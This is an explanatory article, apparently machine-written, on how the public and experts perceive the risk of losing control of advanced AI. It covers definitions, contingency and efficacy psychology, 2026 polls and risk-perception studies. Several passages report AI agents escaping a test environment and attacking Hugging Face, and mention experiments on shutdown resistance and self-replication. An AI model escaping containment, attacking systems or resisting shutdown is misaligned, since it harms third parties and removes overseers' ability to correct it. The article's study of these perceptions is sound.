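# How people judge and react to loss of control by advanced AI

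## What does it mean to lose control, and to feel in control?

Loss of control of AI is a possible future in which AI systems act in ways that nobody can direct, correct or stop. The idea goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although the machines in it never take over. Alan Turing cited the novel when he raised the same worry, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). How people judge this prospect and respond to it is a psychological question, separate from whether it will happen. Psychologists have studied beliefs about control since at least the 1960s, mostly through personality questionnaires, button-pressing tasks and studies of phobias, and they use different terms from AI researchers.

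### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on advanced AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

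If one company or dictator firmly controls a powerful system, that is not loss of control in this sense, however little say everyone else has, because the definition refers to "anyone's" control. It also matters how hard it is to regain control. When a chatbot insults customers and an engineer fixes it the same afternoon, the system has misbehaved, but nobody has lost control of it in this sense.

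Other definitions set different conditions. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which remains in the glossary of the 2026 edition. This condition is slightly different because a way to regain control might exist that nobody has found yet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about regaining that ability. A model that resisted shutdown for a day and then gave way could arguably meet the European definition but not the one from Bengio and colleagues. People who disagree about whether "we could lose control of AI" may simply be thinking of different events.

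Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control in their sense requires three things at once: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and people who deploy them where they can do damage. In February 2026 they judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) covers newer experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown. It treats them as evidence about component abilities and does not claim that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It also allows that loss of control could happen more simply, if people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

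### Sudden seizure and gradual handover

In older accounts, AI systems seize control quickly, perhaps after a jump in their abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process, in which human influence over the main systems of society erodes as AI takes on more of the work and the decisions. Ordinary incentives drive each step, and the process requires neither a hostile machine nor a single breakthrough.

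The speed of a loss of control is easy to confuse with whether the loss is active or passive. Bengio and colleagues call a loss "active" when AI systems undermine human control and "passive" when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. A passive loss would almost have to be gradual, but an active one could be either sudden or gradual, since a system might conceal what it was doing for a long time.

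There is already small-scale evidence for the passive route. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both findings are about individuals doing single tasks. They are far from showing that such effects could add up until a whole society can no longer overrule its machines, and Bengio and colleagues call that kind of accumulation highly speculative.

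Still, some analysts think a gradual loss of control is more likely than a sudden one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) forecasts that it will emerge as AI models gain influence across social, economic and decision-making domains, though there is no past case to check this forecast against. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the gradual scenarios, which it says share the assumption that technological progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose their influence. If that is right, these scenarios depend on steady progress even though they need no sudden leap, and a long plateau would give people time to notice and push back.

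People's perception of a gradual loss of control is awkward to study because there may never be a point at which someone could say that control had gone. The loss happens through thousands of decisions, most of them convenient, whereas a takeover is an event that people can picture and fear.

### Actual control, perceived control, and who holds it

Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms that psychologists had used for control and related ideas. She distinguishes objective control (the control a person actually has), subjective control (the control they believe they have), and experiences of control. People can overestimate or underestimate how much control they have. Someone who presses a lift button several times may feel that this made the lift come sooner. Someone else may give up on a problem they could have solved, as in learned helplessness,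 the passivity that can follow harm a person could not affect.

Researchers can call a belief about control mistaken only if they know how much control there really was. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that experimenters can know this in a laboratory, where they set the odds themselves, but almost never outside it. Nobody knows how much control governments or companies will have over the AI systems of the 2030s, so researchers can't tell whether a survey respondent who answers "none" is right.

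Skinner's other main distinction is between the agents of control (who acts), the means (how they act) and the ends (what results). The agent may be oneself, a group one belongs to (such as a union or an electorate), or somebody acting on one's behalf. Psychologists call this last case proxy control. An aeroplane passenger has at most proxy control over the plane.

Most people could only ever control advanced AI by proxy. An office worker can close a chatbot window, but cannot halt a training run or recall a model from a data centre. Companies can do that, and governments can perhaps compel them to. So when people report feeling that AI is under control or out of control, they are largely reporting how much they trust regulators to understand the technology and executives to accept a loss to keep it safe.

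Much of the older psychological research is about personal control, so it should be applied to AI with care. *Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students* (1970) separated students' beliefs about control over their own lives from their beliefs about what the social system did to Black Americans. It predicted that belief in personal control would go with general competence, and that blaming the system, which looks like an admission of powerlessness, would go with more innovative behaviour. By that reasoning, a person who holds companies and governments responsible for the course of AI need not be passive about it.

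### Contingency: control as a number

Psychologists have a simple measure of how much an action matters. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* gives it in the form usually credited to the psychologist Lorraine Allan:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

The difference, called contingency, runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the action makes the outcome more likely, and a negative value means the action makes it less likely. At zero, the outcome is equally likely with or without the action.

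The measure is useful because it does not depend on how often things turn out well. Suppose a person plays a game on a screen, trying to make a happy face appear instead of a sad one. She presses button 1 on 40 turns and button 2 on another 40.

| | Happy face | Sad face | Chance of a happy face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Button 2 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

If button 1 counts as the action and button 2 as its absence, the contingency is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. She saw 60 happy faces in 80 turns and influenced none of them. According to *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience*, people in her position still tend to report some control, but they report little or none when the happy face appears only a quarter of the time, even though the contingency is zero in both cases.

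Ten years of advanced AI without a disaster would be like a long run of happy faces in this game. They would be some reason to think disaster unlikely, but they would not show that anyone's precautions had made the difference. Showing that requires the other half of the formula, the chance of disaster without the precautions, which we can only estimate because we can't rerun the same years without them.

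Contingency also depends on whose action is being measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that an international treaty would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 4%. The contingency for the treaty is −0.06, which is large when the outcome might be human extinction. The contingency for one citizen's letter supporting the treaty is close to zero. "Nothing I do matters" and "what we do matters a lot" can therefore both be accurate, and someone who says nothing they do matters may well believe that collective action does.

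### Locus of control, efficacy and fatalism

Contingency is a fact about the world, or about an experimenter's program. Three psychological concepts describe people's beliefs about it, and people tend to confuse the three in everyday talk.

Locus of control is a general outlook on life. People with an internal locus believe that their own behaviour determines what happens to them, while people with an external locus credit chance or other people. The American psychologist Julian Rotter published the standard questionnaire in 1966. It has 29 items, six of them filler, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. For each item, respondents must choose between two statements. One pair, which UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)* reproduces, offers the view that bad luck is partly to blame for many of the unhappy things in people's lives and the view that misfortunes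 result from people's own mistakes. Such items don't concern any particular danger, so a score is at best an indirect guide to what somebody thinks about AI.

Efficacy is more specific. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished an outcome expectancy, which is a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to a certain result, from an efficacy expectation, which is the conviction that one can carry the behaviour out. To show that efficacy differs from locus of control, he gave the example of a child who cannot grasp arithmetic and believes that grades depend entirely on skill. The child's locus of control is fully internal, and this gives the child reason to despair, because the child lacks the skill.

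People can therefore give up for two reasons. They may doubt that they can do what is necessary, or they may be sure that they can but expect it to change nothing. Bandura argued that people who doubt their ability need skills and confidence, while those who expect no effect need an environment that responds to them. Research on hazards often uses "efficacy" to cover both the belief that one can act and the belief that acting will help, and extends it to what people can do together, which makes this broader sense more useful for AI.

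There is good evidence that people's beliefs about what they can do match their behaviour, at least for tasks they can try right away. Bandura reported an experiment with adults who had severe snake phobias. Some handled a boa constrictor with a therapist's help, some only watched the therapist do it, and a control group had no treatment. The participants marked which of 18 increasingly frightening tasks they thought they could do, and then tried them. Their judgements matched their performance on 89% of the tasks after guided handling and on 86% after watching. But these participants could test their beliefs quickly and get a clear result. A citizen who doubts that she can influence AI policy has no equivalent test, and she may doubt it for years without getting evidence either way.

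Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. In the formula, a fatalist sets the contingency to zero for every action by every agent, including governments. A fatalist can be certain that AI will turn out fine or certain that it will end in catastrophe, regardless of policy. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% but thinks a treaty could halve it is not a fatalist.

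One person can score quite differently on locus of control, efficacy and fatalism. For example, an electrician who credits hard work for the business she built has an internal locus of control. She thinks strict licensing of AI developers would work, but she has no idea how she or her trade association could help bring it about, so her efficacy is low when it comes to her own part. She is not a fatalist, because she believes a determined government could pass the law tomorrow. If she came to think that neither a law nor anything else could work, she would become a fatalist about AI without changing her mind about her business.

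### How likely, how bad, how reversible, and who can act

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. They call the likelihood of loss of control uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, and experts disagree about both. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If a survey asks only how worried people are, a member of the public who thinks loss of control is nearly certain but would leave the world worse but liveable may give the same answer as one who thinks it is unlikely but would end everything.

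People also have to judge whether the loss could be undone. The definition settles part of this, since it covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but it leaves open which of the two applies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on that difference. It also separates permanence from severity. A loss that nobody can reverse need not end in extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lock in a worse future than people would otherwise have had. Respondents who have never seen the definition may picture something much easier to repair.

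The last judgement is whether anyone can act on the risk, which depends on the timing. Before a loss of control, many actions might still change the odds. Afterwards, if control is impossible to regain, "nothing anyone does will bring it back" is correct, but applying it to the years before the loss is fatalism.

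## How many people fear losing control of AI?

In polls from September 2026, most American adults worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, or that it might threaten human survival. Pollsters usually ask about the speed of development, extinction or what the government should do, and rarely about loss of control in the strict sense. The share of people who are worried varies a lot with the question.

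### Polls from autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. That figure measures what people want, and may include people who think AI will always obey its makers. About as many people said protecting workers was extremely or very important.

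In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order. It puts the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73%, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, comments there that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The more common fear is therefore that people will misuse AI, which can happen without anyone losing control of it.

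The research firm Public First, working for Politico, asked 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant added the first three groups together and reported in its headline that 63% of Americans believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse (*Politico*, 2026). The sum is correct, but the largest of the three groups chose "moderate risk", which had no number attached, so one respondent may have meant 2% and another 40%.

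Some of the 17% may be fatalistic, as Landymore describes them, but their answers can't show this because the question did not cover whether a ban or anything else could still prevent the disaster.

Of the same respondents, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News found that most people preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Support may have been higher partly because this pause had a stated purpose and a condition for ending it. In the same survey, a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, yet nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated.

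They have less confidence in the people who would have to act for them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a January 2026 Fox News survey in which 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down slightly from 39% in 2023. If ordinary people can control AI only through their representatives, these answers are better evidence of how much control they feel they have than answers to questions about doom.

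### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Kommersant cites the attack as one reason for the alarm that followed. Landymore reports that in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a rival company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because of safety concerns. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

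The Politico poll began the day after Amodei's essay, during the news coverage, and there is no earlier round of the same question for comparison. The question about speed has a longer record. Four polls in 2026 included a version of it. The first was the Fox News survey in January, and the others were Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a May poll for the Economist reported by YouGov (2026), and the AP-NORC poll.

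| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News, in RealClearPolling | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | Economist/YouGov | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

A dash marks a figure that the article does not give. The share saying "too fast" was about the same in late September as in February, and lower than in May. But the pollsters offered different answers. Pew has 16% "not sure", while the AP-NORC answers add up to 99% without such a group. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75% said "too fast" in February, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. This difference is not enough to conclude that Americans became calmer over a summer in which AI agents attacked a company. Some people who would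 have told Pew they weren't sure probably chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, but nobody can say how many.

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one. The center asked the same people the same question again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 of the original respondents answered both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the negative share at 41.9% in the first round and 39.5% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

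Among those respondents, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real shift, but general pessimism about AI had not shifted. However, the interviews ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the company's technical report published in August. The Annenberg figures are therefore a baseline from before most of the news. Surveying the same people a third time would test the effect of the news much better than comparing one pollster's September results with another's from February.

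YouGov asked one question about extinction both before and after the summer. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals could have come at any point in those three years, during which chatbots went from a novelty to a household tool. The events of the summer can't fully explain it, because conservatives could read about them too, and their concern barely changed.

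The political divide varies across other polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but 17% of each group were almost certain of it. CBS News reports that views don't closely follow partisanship.

Even a clear rise in worry between June and September would not prove that the attack on Hugging Face had caused it. The resignation, the slowdown essay and an election campaign in which data centres had become an issue all fell within a few weeks. Worry was also rising before any of this. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Quinnipiac found 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. To isolate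 the effect of the summer's events, researchers would have to know what the same people would have thought without them, which the contingency formula requires but which is never available outside the laboratory.

### Why the figures conflict

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) appeared in March 2026, when polls already showed widespread unease. It describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who asked 402 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, about their attitudes to AI. Most disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", and participants agreed somewhat more with positive statements about AI. But the answers date from June 2023, and one randomly assigned group had talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes just before the questions.

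The date explains part of the conflict. In YouGov's 2023 readings, fewer than half of liberals and fewer than half of conservatives were concerned about the end of humanity, so the two sources roughly agree about that year. Question wording explains the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2023, one month after the Prolific study, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. Public opinion is unlikely to have reversed within a month. It is much easier to agree that governments should guard against something terrible than to say "I worry" about a robot takeover, and a person can consistently do only the first. The audience also matters, since only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates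 agreed with the same statement in 2024.

When people rate many worries about AI, loss of control tends to rank in the middle. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which researchers at Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, showed 403 Americans 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time. Participants were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Neither superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) nor giving up more and more control to AI systems made the top four. Yet participants were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about every item except the suffering of AI systems themselves, so a poll on any one of the other 15 could have produced an alarming headline.

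Travis M. also found that people who worried more about one of the concerns tended to worry more about all the others (the average correlation was 0.48), and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So some of the people who tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival may have thought about AI escaping control, while others may be using the question to express a general dislike of AI.

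In April 2026, Chapman University researchers surveyed 1,221 American adults about fears of every kind and, for the first time, asked specifically about AI. Two AI fears made the top ten, both about ordinary institutions working worse. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, which ranked seventh. Fear of corrupt officials ranked first, at 61.1%.

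Asking people to name their fears is a harder test than asking them to rate fears from a list, because a fear has to come to mind first. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story on the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including the loss of his own job to self-driving trucks. He also talked about the film *Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Depending on the question, a pollster could count him as fearing an AI takeover, fearing unemployment or feeling powerless.

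Some respondents have no reason to fear loss of control because they don't think AI can act on its own. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. Someone who agrees can consistently be very worried about criminals or governments using AI and not at all worried about AI escaping human control. Respondents also saw more danger for society than for themselves, with 48.6% choosing one of the top two risk ratings for society and 24.1% for themselves. The Clearer Thinking study found the same gap, so people will usually report less worry when asked about "your life" than when asked about the country.

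Surveys use the word "control" in more than one sense. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* cites a finding that 86% of businesses agree that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. That is close to the eight in ten from the AP-NORC poll, but it is about who owns the software and the data.

### Russia and the 20-country study

The most direct question about loss of control comes from Russia. On 3–6 November 2026, the polling group Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% somewhat justified. The newspaper gives the total as "more than 60%", but its figures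 add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears were exaggerated, and 10% could not answer. The survey doesn't show how many people have these fears, since someone can consider a fear justified without feeling it.

Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The pattern seems to be reversed in the United States. The Associated Press reports more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Eom and colleagues found that adults aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to rate AI as risky for society. The American questions are about AI in general, so the contrast may come from the wording or from a real difference between the countries. Finding out would require asking the same question in both.

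The largest international comparison asked about something narrower, the fear of AI in six specific jobs. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, including Nigeria and South Korea. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needs each of eight traits, such as warmth and fairness. They then rated how far AI at its full potential could have these traits, and how much they feared AI in each job. People were more afraid when they saw a bigger gap between the traits a job needs and the traits AI could have. For example, someone who thinks a judge must above all be fair, and doubts that a machine can be, will fear an AI judge more than someone who thinks machines are impartial. The researchers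 could also predict differences in fear between countries from the same two ratings.

None of this measures fear of losing control of AI, because an AI judge whose rulings a higher court can overturn is still under human control. But in scenarios where humans lose control gradually, they hand over such jobs one at a time. If Dong and colleagues are right, people will most resist handing over jobs they think need qualities that machines lack, and may hand over the rest with little fear, regardless of the effect on human control overall.

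Dong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. Another study they cite found that Chinese participants cared less about controlling AI, and more about connecting with it, than European Americans did. The regional figures date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and are a poor guide to what people in East and Southeast Asia think now. Still, they are a reason not to assume that American polls reflect opinion worldwide.

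### Experts, and the audience at a Harvard talk

Experts disagree at least as much as the public. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares summarise, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority with high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs tended to cluster into two views, which he calls "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". The first is that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The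 second is that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

The statement about turning AIs off is the most relevant to control, and only 35% of the experts agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics averaged 2.93, which is almost neutral. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence (in this survey, AI better at science than the best human scientists) to arrive soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

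Field's evidence for two distinct worldviews is a set of correlations between answers. These show that certain beliefs tend to occur together, but most people could still hold views somewhere in between. Many clearly do, since at least a fifth of the sample agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed). The low response rate is another weakness, because people with strong opinions about AI risk are more likely to answer an email about it. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to.

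Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

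Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a discussion of AI risk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges to say how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

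The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the respondents did not change their answer. The ranges were so wide that a few people could move the median by 20 points. The mean, which the researchers estimated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, but this group is too small to support any conclusion about experts.

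These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would continue largely without outside interference, so someone could answer 70% and still believe that regulation would remove most of the danger.

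## Why does a risk feel worse when no one seems to control it?

Polls about AI rarely show why some dangers worry people more than others. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s for many kinds of hazard. Cars kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. The usual explanation is that when people judge a hazard, they consider other factors besides its death toll, such as how much anyone can control it.

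### How psychologists map hazards

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and football. Psychologists call their method the psychometric paradigm. It has four steps:

1. People rate every hazard on several scales, often with seven points. One scale might run from "controllable" to "uncontrollable", another from "voluntary" to "involuntary", and others might cover dread or familiarity.
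2. Researchers average the ratings, so that each hazard has one score per scale.
3. They check which scales move together. If the hazards that people rate as uncontrollable are mostly the ones they also rate as deadly, those two scales are correlated. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for all these correlations.
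4. They give each hazard a score on each factor and compare the scores with other judgements, such as how strictly the government should regulate the hazard.

Fischhoff and colleagues had participants rate risks on nine scales, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of what the ratings had in common. These dimensions helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Participants generally thought current risks were too high.

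Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) presented a larger map, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. He called the two main factors dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards score high on dread risk if people see them as uncontrollable, frightening, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the danger and who benefits. They score high on unknown risk if people see them as new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

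Bicycles score low on both factors and nuclear reactor accidents score high on both, so they fall in opposite corners of this map. A cyclist chooses to ride and can steer and brake, although she may overestimate how well her skill protects her. If she crashes, she knows at once, and the crash probably won't hurt anyone else. People who live near a reactor may never have agreed to it, and they can do nothing to stop an accident that might kill many of them. They can't see or smell radiation, and a resulting cancer might take decades to appear.

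According to Slovic, dread risk affects what people want done about a hazard more than unknown risk does. The higher a hazard's dread risk, the riskier people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed yearly deaths more closely. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. Loss of control of AI has no yearly death toll, so researchers can't use one to decide whether the public or the experts are closer to the truth.

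Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time but was enormously costly for the industry, because people took it as a sign that the operators did not understand or control the technology. An AI incident that does little direct damage, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could change public opinion in the same way.

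### Is lack of control part of dread?

Slovic's dread factor shows that people tend to see uncontrollable hazards as frightening and deadly, but not that the lack of control causes the fear. Reactor accidents differ from bicycles in almost every way, so no analysis of such ratings can fully separate the effect of control from the effect of mass death. To separate them, researchers would need to describe the same hazard to two groups and change only how controllable it is.

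Perceived lack of control does not always go together with dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports on how Americans perceived the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences went together in all four cases, but in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third factor. This makes sense for diseases, since someone may dread a virus and still believe she can avoid it by staying at home.

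If the same applies to AI, people could believe that nobody controls it and still not dread it, perhaps because they expect it to be harmless. They could also dread it while trusting the government to control it. Measuring only dread would then reveal little about perceived control. Infectious diseases are a limited guide, though, because respondents had already lived through COVID-19, while nobody has lived through a loss of control of AI.

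Psychologists have also meant different things by "control". Fischhoff and colleagues asked how far people exposed to a hazard could avoid death through their own skill or diligence. No personal skill would protect an accountant from an AI system that had escaped its developers, so loss of control of AI falls at or near the uncontrollable end of that scale. But the scale leaves out proxy control, where someone else manages the risk on a person's behalf. A competent regulator, for example, might have been able to prevent the escape.

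### How 300 Italian workers rated generative AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the psychometric method to seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of passwords and other credentials, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, 156 of whom worked in IT. Participants rated how risky each hazard was from 1 to 7, then rated it on five dread scales and four unknown-risk scales.

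Generative AI was the least familiar hazard, averaging 4.50 for unknown risk. The next highest, sharing information on social media, averaged 3.56. AI's dread score of 4.39 was in the middle of the range, a little below malware at 4.73. Yet participants gave AI an overall risk of only 3.94, compared with 6.27 for malware, and rated only internet browsing as safer. AI's overall rating was much lower than a simple sum of dread and unfamiliarity would predict.

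Differences between participants help explain this. Those who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it less familiar did not (−0.05). So these workers could find AI strange and poorly understood without thinking it dangerous.

Carbone and colleagues averaged five dread scales, only one of which ran from controllable to uncontrollable harmful effects, so the averages can hide what people think about control. Suppose a worker gives one hazard 7 for uncontrollability and 2, 2, 4 and 5 on the other dread scales. She gives another hazard 1 for uncontrollability and 6, 6, 4 and 3 on the rest. Both hazards have a dread score of 4, although she thinks the harmful effects of the first are much harder to control.

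Participants also read a description of generative AI as software that creates text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. The description did not suggest that such software acts on its own or resists being switched off. The study therefore shows how workers saw the AI tools of early 2025, alongside other threats to their data. An IT company that employs one of the researchers funded the study, although this does not obviously favour any particular result.

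### What 1,100 Germans and 119 experts thought of AI's future

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a much wider range of possibilities. Each of 1,100 people in Germany rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each possibility was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Some of the statements are about losing control, but the survey did not measure dread or perceived control.

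In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same team compared the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom lived in Germany. The team recruited the experts through personal contacts and published email addresses, so the group may not represent the field. About half of the experts called themselves "well-informed" or said they had only basic knowledge.

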